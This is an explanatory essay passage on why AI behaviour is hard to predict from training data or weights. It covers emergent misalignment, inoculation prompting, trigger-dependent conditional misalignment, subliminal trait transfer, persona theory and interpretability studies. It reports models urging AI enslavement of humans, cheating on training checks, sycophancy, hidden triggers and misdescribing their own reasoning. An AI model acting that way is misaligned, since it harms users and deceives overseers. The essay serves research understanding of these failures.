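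The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new requests, as expected. But it also changed in conversations unrelated to code. When the researchers asked what it would do as ruler of the world, or told it that they were bored, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. A GPT-4o judge rated 20 percent of its answers to eight such questions as misaligned, and none of the original model's. The rate was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley's group called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

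They also trained a model on the same insecure programs but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code, for example to use in teaching. This model did not show the same broad change, and neither did one trained on secure code. They concluded that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content.

Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training chat models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. The models had between half a billion and 32 billion weights, and the rates of misalignment were as high as 40 percent. Betley's group also found it in a model that had only learned to predict text, so it doesn't depend on the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

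Nobody seems to have predicted any of this from the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts that Betley's group discovered the effect by accident. One explanation, in hindsight, is that people who slip security flaws into other people's programs are often malicious. That explanation works less well for an experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, where Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on questions about art, music and literature, with answers that expressed odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also caused some emergent misalignment, while answers with popular tastes did not.

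The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it and at first found that a few good examples could reverse it almost at once. That reversal depended largely on differences in answer length. When the answers were similar in length, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 sets of training examples. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, and they warn that the rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned.

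### Training a model not to speak Spanish

The teaching control suggested a way to change what a model learns without changing the answers it trains on. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of every example. When they tested the new model without the instruction, it answered in English but still often used capitals. They call this *inoculation prompting* because an instruction that brings out a trait during training protects the model from acquiring it.

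They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so that training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a model answers in Spanish with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g+c)}}$$

where $g$ is its general tendency and $c$ is the effect of an instruction, which is zero when the instruction is absent. The model starts with $g = -5$, so it rarely speaks Spanish. Training raises $g + c$ to 4. If the instruction is present, each step changes $g$ and $c$ equally. The instruction to speak Spanish starts with $c = 7$, because the model already follows instructions, and an unrelated one starts with $c = 0$.

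| Instruction during training | Final $g$ | Spanish with the instruction | Spanish without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | n/a | 98% |
| To speak Spanish | −4 | 98% | 2% |
| Unrelated | −0.5 | 98% | 38% |

When the model is instructed to speak Spanish, it has little left to learn, so its general tendency to speak Spanish barely changes. The unrelated instruction also helps, because the model learns to speak Spanish partly in response to that instruction. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) point out that a fixed but arbitrary instruction can keep a trait from appearing when the instruction is absent, which makes some experiments on inoculation hard to interpret. Such an instruction can also weaken traits that developers want to keep. This may be why GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals less well when Tan's group inoculated it against Spanish.

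The meaning of the instruction still matters. For the insecure code, an instruction describing the model as malicious and evil greatly reduced emergent misalignment, while a neutral one about writing code did not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation lowered the rate from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three models, and that instructions describing the trait worked better than placebos.

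Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique on cheating in programming tasks, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In four of five comparisons, instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The calculation above would predict this. It doesn't explain the fifth comparison, in which instructions to cheat protected the model much better than unrelated ones, even though no instruction made the original model cheat.

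The effect of an instruction can also depend on earlier training. Tan's group first taught a small model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with "You are Bob" as the only instruction, and this kept it from learning to speak Spanish in general. Someone who read only the second set of examples would have had no reason to expect this, because they contained no statement that Bob speaks Spanish.

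### When cheating is allowed

These experiments used answers prepared in advance. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a model that learned to cheat during production training, the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its products. The model wrote its own answers and was rewarded when they passed automatic checks. Learning to cheat also made it misaligned in other ways. When the researchers changed the instructions to say that cheating was acceptable, this wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still learned to cheat.

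A reward for passing the tests had different effects depending on the sentence in front of the task. Anyone predicting a model's behavior from its training data therefore has to count that sentence as part of the example. A model that cheats after reading that cheating is allowed may learn only to follow instructions, but one that cheats without permission may learn to disregard what people want.

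Results differ on how specific the instruction needs to be. Mallen notes that general permission worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while Wichers's group got the best results from instructions that described the exact way of cheating. Small changes in wording can matter too. To keep a model from learning to agree with wrong solutions, Wichers's group told it during training to behave as if the user's solution was correct. The instruction worked much less well when they replaced "Behave" with "Respond", a change that few readers of the data would have expected to make any difference.

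Protection also doesn't ensure that a model learns the right behavior. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that models trained with inoculation prompting rarely rejected a user's false claim in favor of the correct answer.

### Bored on a fishing trip

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that some of these apparently safe models misbehave when a question resembles their training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when users said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when users said they were bored on a fishing trip. A careful reader of the training data might have predicted that fish would matter, but perhaps not that the model would also misbehave when nobody had asked for a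 recipe.

In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers. They then asked the usual questions, with and without an instruction to put the answer in a template for a Python text string.

| Model, with 90% insecure code | Usual questions | Same questions, Python template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% misaligned | 25.0% misaligned |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

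Further training on 10,000 helpful answers didn't remove the effect of the template. The original teaching control was also less safe than it had seemed. After training on the control's examples, GPT-4.1 did well on the usual questions but became misaligned when the questions included cues from the training requests, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

Inoculated models have the same weakness. In the calculation about Spanish, the model still speaks Spanish 98 percent of the time when the instruction is present. Dubiński and colleagues found that similar but harmless instructions, and instructions with the opposite meaning, could also bring the misalignment back. The effect was smaller but persisted when the model had written its own training answers or when the answers included reasoning. Anthropic's training probably had both features, so its models may be less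 vulnerable than the ones in the study.

Predicting which questions will trigger such a model requires knowing which ones the network represents as similar to its training examples. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity between the network's internal activity on two prompts predicted this better than similarity between their texts.

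### An owl in a list of numbers

In all these cases, the training examples were visibly connected to the behavior, if only by an odd taste or a Python template. In a 2025 experiment described in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) removed that visible connection. They told a model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384. A filter removed any answer that contained more than numbers and punctuation. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. Asked for its favorite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Lists from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. Cloud's group called this *subliminal learning*.

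Misalignment spread in the same way. The group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had this teacher write lists of numbers, and removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. When the teacher wrote solutions to school math problems instead, the student's rate was about 8 percent, even though the researchers had removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

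Putting the data into a model's prompt instead of training on it didn't change the model's choice of animal, so the model apparently couldn't detect the preference for owls by reading the numbers either. Training usually had no effect if the teacher and student had different starting weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, but they reportedly began with the same weights.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose that a teacher and a student begin with the same weights, and the teacher takes a small step of gradient descent toward any goal. If the student then takes a small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, the two changes in the weights satisfy

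$$\Delta_{\text{student}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{teacher}} \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, except in the rare case where their changes are exactly at right angles.

A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, can show the effect. Suppose its tendency to name an owl is $a + b$, and its output for a list of numbers is $2a - b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both weights to 0.1, which also raises its output for numbers from 0 to 0.1. The student trains only to match that 0.1. Gradient descent changes $a$ twice as much as $b$ and in the opposite direction, so the student ends at (0.04, −0.02). Its tendency to name an owl is now 0.02, although it never trained on owls.

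Suppose a different network gives the same output for numbers but has a tendency of $b - a$ to name an owl. The same training would lower that tendency to −0.06. The training data consist of the number 0.1 in both cases, so nobody could tell from the data alone whether training would raise or lower the student's tendency to name an owl. They would also need to know how the student's weights affect both outputs.

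The theorem covers one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many. It also assumes that the teacher changed through gradient descent, but the owl teacher had only received an instruction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. It also notes that OpenAI doesn't reveal how it fine-tunes its models, which makes the explanation hard to check for GPT-4.1. If the paper is right, a prediction would have to account for the training method as well as the starting weights.

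The training data alone can't predict what the objective leaves open, because the same lists had different effects on different models. But a record showing that a misaligned copy of the same model had written the lists would have given a developer reason to distrust them, whatever they contained.

### What sort of person would write this?

Most training text has a more recognizable author than a list of numbers does. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use this to predict the effects of training. They argue that a model learns from human text to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example pairs a request with an answer, so one asks what sort of character would answer that request that way. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

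Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, don't claim the idea is new. Writers had proposed versions of it since 2022, and experiments in 2025 found supporting evidence in the models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly affected emergent misalignment. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters.

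One version of the account treats training examples as evidence about the character, which the model uses according to Bayes' rule. Suppose that the Assistant is initially 98 percent likely to be helpful and 2 percent likely to be malicious. A malicious character adds a security flaw to 80 percent of programs, and a helpful one does so by mistake in 1 percent. A single flawed program then raises the probability of malice to

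$$\frac{0.02\times 0.8}{0.02\times 0.8+0.98\times 0.01} = 62\%$$

If the user asked for a flaw and both characters would have provided it, the probability stays at 2 percent. This accounts for both emergent misalignment and the teaching control.

But this version can't be quite right. By the same calculation, a second flawed program would raise the probability of malice to 99 percent, and 6,000 would leave no practical doubt. After that many examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20 percent of the time. A malicious character might often hide its malice, and the flaws might also suggest a careless programmer, but the account doesn't include a weight for either possibility.

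Predicting behavior from the training data has had some success with other kinds of data. A model that learned to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States had 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century. Another model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, it used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Tice and colleagues tested this more directly in 2026 by adding descriptions of AI behavior to a model's early training text. The finished assistant behaved worse when the descriptions were of bad behavior and better when they were of good behavior.

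Subliminal learning is harder to fit into the account. Lists of numbers don't seem more typical of someone who loves owls than of anyone else, so a reader who asked what sort of character wrote them would have predicted no change. The Python template is also hard to explain this way, since a request for a particular format is a strange reason for a helpful character to become malicious. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn separate characters for separate contexts. That fits their results, but a reader would still have to work out which details of a prompt will produce which character.

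Marks and colleagues discuss behavior that a human character would be unlikely to show, such as when Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself again. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character but did it badly, much as a novelist might give a scientist a false line about physics. This is possible, but if any behavior that doesn't suit the character can count as bad acting, the account becomes hard to prove wrong.

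They leave open how much of a model's behavior the character explains. In one of their tests, a user planned to flip a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one. The model had to continue the user's message, not reply to it. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Before its later training, the same model showed no such preference on average. The Assistant was not supposed to be speaking in the user's message, so either its preferences had spread to other text or something besides the character was affecting the output.

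Reinforcement learning could also make the account less reliable. A comment on *The persona selection model* cites *AI 2027*, a forecast in which developers eventually use more computation for this training than for imitating text, and the training distorts the character. Marks and colleagues agree that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that don't belong to any character. They did not find the account less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded such training, but they describe this as an impression and did not measure it.

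## Can a network's design be read off its weights?

A network's objective and training data are indirect evidence about what it will do. Its weights determine its behavior completely, but a list of weights doesn't show what any of them is for. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study a network's weights and internal activity to try to work out the procedure it follows. Their clearest success, from 2023, was with a tiny network that had a single task.

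### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

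Nanda's group found that the network had arranged the numbers around a circle. It turns each number into a rotation and adds two numbers by combining their rotations, using a rule from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Here $p$ is 113, and $k$ is the number of full turns that the numbers from 0 to 112 make around the circle. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is zero or a multiple of $p$, which is when $c$ is the right answer.

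The procedure is easier to follow for 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer is 2. With $k = 1$, each unit is a turn of 72 degrees, so 3 and 4 together make 504 degrees. That is one full turn plus 144 degrees, which is the position of 2.

| Answer $c$ | Score with $k=1$ | Score with $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
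| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The second circle widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores fairly well on one circle scores badly on the other. This matters more when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113, a single circle would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network used five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

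### Taking the circles away

A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. But a formula can fit a network's output without describing how the network produces it, so the researchers also removed parts of the network.

When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, it fell by 70 percent, so the rest had only been adding noise. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer roughly followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activity with the formula's values raised the loss by 3 percent and left the accuracy unchanged. They then blocked the ten signals that the last layer reads from these neurons, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The loss rose to 5.27, worse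 than the 4.73 of a network that assigns equal probability to all 113 answers. Because this last test removed the signals together, it could detect parts that matter only in combination. Thompson's program had missed such parts because it disabled his circuit's cells one at a time.

Someone who assumes the finished network succeeds can predict all its answers from the task alone. Knowing the procedure also helps to predict what a damaged or half-trained network will do. The researchers tested how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies. This score began to improve before the network's performance on new pairs did. But they had identified the five frequencies from the finished network, and they say they have no general way to predict when performance on new pairs will jump.

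Which frequencies a network uses seems to be partly luck. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds, for a similar network, that frequencies compete within each neuron and that the starting weights determine which one dominates. The circles have a free-floating rationale, since they lower the loss, but there may be no such rationale for using frequency 14 rather than 15. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) adds that the usefulness of circles doesn't explain why gradient descent finds them. It tries to derive them from the training data and the first gradients, which would let researchers predict some of a network's structure before training it.

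The task was also favorable because the trigonometry was already known, so the researchers could recognize it when they found it. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that exact analysis is harder for other modular operations, because some have no such trigonometric formula.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found a second procedure. They called the one that Nanda's group had described the Clock. It has to multiply quantities that depend on the two numbers, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism, the part that controls how much each token draws on the others. When the researchers held attention constant, the network still learned to add perfectly, but it used a procedure that they named the Pizza. It finds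 the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out the answer from the direction of that midpoint. Its score for an answer is approximately

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On an ordinary clock face, it is 0.87 for 1 and 3 but zero for 1 and 7, which lie opposite each other and so have their midpoint at the center of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the center, so the Pizza procedure can't distinguish that pair from 1 and 7, even though their sums are 10 and 8.

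A network with several circles can hide this weakness, because two numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When the researchers kept only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs with certain differences and to 32.8 percent overall, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Nobody could have predicted this contrast from the task, since both complete networks added perfectly.

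When the researchers varied the strength of attention between constant and normal, networks switched sharply from one procedure to the other. Wider networks switched at a higher attention strength. Many networks used neither procedure, and only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers on circles at all. So the objective and the data together did not determine the design. The architecture explains part of the difference, since the typical Clock and Pizza networks had different kinds of attention.

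In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza networks use the same procedure. They downloaded one of the original Clock networks and found that the signals entering its first layer of neurons formed the same flat disc as in a Pizza network. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two kinds were almost indistinguishable by this measure. In a third kind, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the signals formed the surface of a doughnut. They count this kind as part of the same family because flattening the doughnut in the right way gives the disc. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a common procedure, at a more abstract level.

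Part of this dispute is about how coarsely to describe a design. Dennett's chess player could likewise treat the parts of a machine as strategy-generators or as transistors. A coarse description is enough to predict that both networks will add correctly, but not to predict which sums will fail if someone removes all but one of the circles. The difference that Zhong's group measured still matters for that prediction.

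### Two skulls

Networks can have the same architecture and give the same outputs but differ inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its color, so the picture shows everything the network does.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose which would be parents of the next generation. Visitors often had no target and chose whatever looked interesting. The researchers converted the bred network into standard layers, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to match the bred network's picture of a skull. The two networks' pictures looked identical.

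Each neuron's activity across the pixels also makes a picture, so the researchers could see how each network built up the skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's neurons showed irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the last layer. The researchers call this a *fractured entangled representation* because the network handles the two halves of the face separately and mixes features that should be independent.

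Changing one weight in the bred network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink, whereas changing single weights in the trained network distorted the whole picture. The bred network's ancestry helps explain the difference, since its ancestors' pictures became symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull.

One possible objection is that the trained network is orderly too, but its features are spread over many neurons and can't be seen in single ones. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) makes a general claim like this in its title. But when Kumar and colleagues tried combinations of neurons and also changed the weights in random directions, the trained network still looked disorganized. They chose which changes to single weights to show, which could have favored their view, but they also published the full set.

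The cause of the difference is less clear. Picbreeder's algorithm starts with very small networks and gradually adds neurons, which may encourage simple structure whoever does the selecting. But an earlier study used the same kind of algorithm to evolve networks toward fixed Picbreeder images, with no people choosing, and got much more bloated networks. This suggests that people's open-ended choices mattered, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The evidence also comes from a few small networks that each draw one picture, so it may not apply to large models, which train on far more varied data.

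Knowing a network's internal design helps predict what further training will do, even if every output is already correct. For example, two networks might both output a number's distance from zero, but the first uses one slope for both sides and the second has a separate slope for negative numbers. If an engineer retrains both on positive numbers until the slope for those numbers rises from 1 to 1.1, the first will also change its answer for −10 from 10 to 11, while the second will still answer 10.

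Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a related prediction. They repeatedly retrained networks on part of a picture, first toward a variation and then back to the original, and measured the damage to the rest. The Picbreeder networks forgot substantially less than conventionally trained ones. However, the test used variations that suited the Picbreeder networks' structure, and they acknowledge that unsuitable or overly large changes can break that structure.

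### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models resemble the network trained to draw the skull. When they told GPT-3 that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly counted nine things in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it counted ten every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned one procedure for counting everything or several that all work, and we can't tell which from its correct answers.

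In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, produced some of its answers. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and finds that a 6 and a 9 give a final 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave the method taught in school, carrying the one, which did not match the procedure they had traced.

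An account like this lets us predict errors. If the rough estimate fell from 92 to 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten. A fault in the other path would produce an answer close to 95 with the wrong last digit. Someone who knew only that the model was good at arithmetic would have no reason to expect either kind of mistake.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior they could explain, because they chose the prompts and even a successful diagram leaves out part of the computation. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that developers don't understand how their models do most of what they do.

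There seems to be no comparable figure for the largest models of 2026, and researchers have yet to agree on what to look for inside a network. Many methods assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found that researchers have not consistently treated this assumption as falsifiable. They argue that it is a definite claim only when researchers specify the model, the location within it, the meaning of the concept and the test data. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes the existing candidates for the basic units of a network's activity and proposes a new way to identify them. Researchers avoided most of these problems with the modular addition network because they knew its only task and could test it on every possible input.

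### Is 37 a mistake?

The network that adds modulo 113 outputs 37 when given 100 and 50, and its weights fully explain why. But if a shopkeeper used the network to add prices, 37 would be a mistake. Nothing in the weights shows whether the network is for adding modulo 113, which it does almost perfectly, or for ordinary addition, which it gets wrong whenever the sum is more than 112.

The philosopher Saul Kripke made a similar point about people in 1982. He invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Suppose a man has never added numbers as large as 57. His past answers fit both operations. Kripke argued that the man's dispositions don't settle which operation he meant by "plus" either, because they determine what he will say about 68 and 57 but not what he ought to say, given what he meant all along.

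A network's training history can supply a standard of correctness. On a selected-effect account, 37 is correct, since training kept the circles because they reduced errors in addition modulo 113. On a causal-role account, someone first has to choose which capacity the circles are supposed to contribute to, and the shopkeeper and the researchers would choose different ones.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that are harder to judge. They were trained on sums modulo a fixed number, but the training data contained so many wrong answers that they never learned to add, and their accuracy was 0.40 percent. Their weights nevertheless contained much of the structure needed for adding on a circle. The researchers extracted this structure and used it to build idealized networks, which reached 95.8 percent accuracy. The original networks could be called adders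 that don't work, or they could be credited with some successes, because training had also rewarded them for reproducing the wrong answers. Someone who found only the weights could guess from the circular structure that the training data had involved addition, but not whether anyone had wanted the network to add.

A network's training history doesn't always settle the question either. Lehman and Stanley observe that the absolute value function and a triangle wave are identical between −1 and 1. A network could learn either function from examples in that range with no training error. Given the input 2, one network would output 2 and the other 0. Both have the same training data and objective, so only someone who knows what the experimenter wanted can say which network is wrong.
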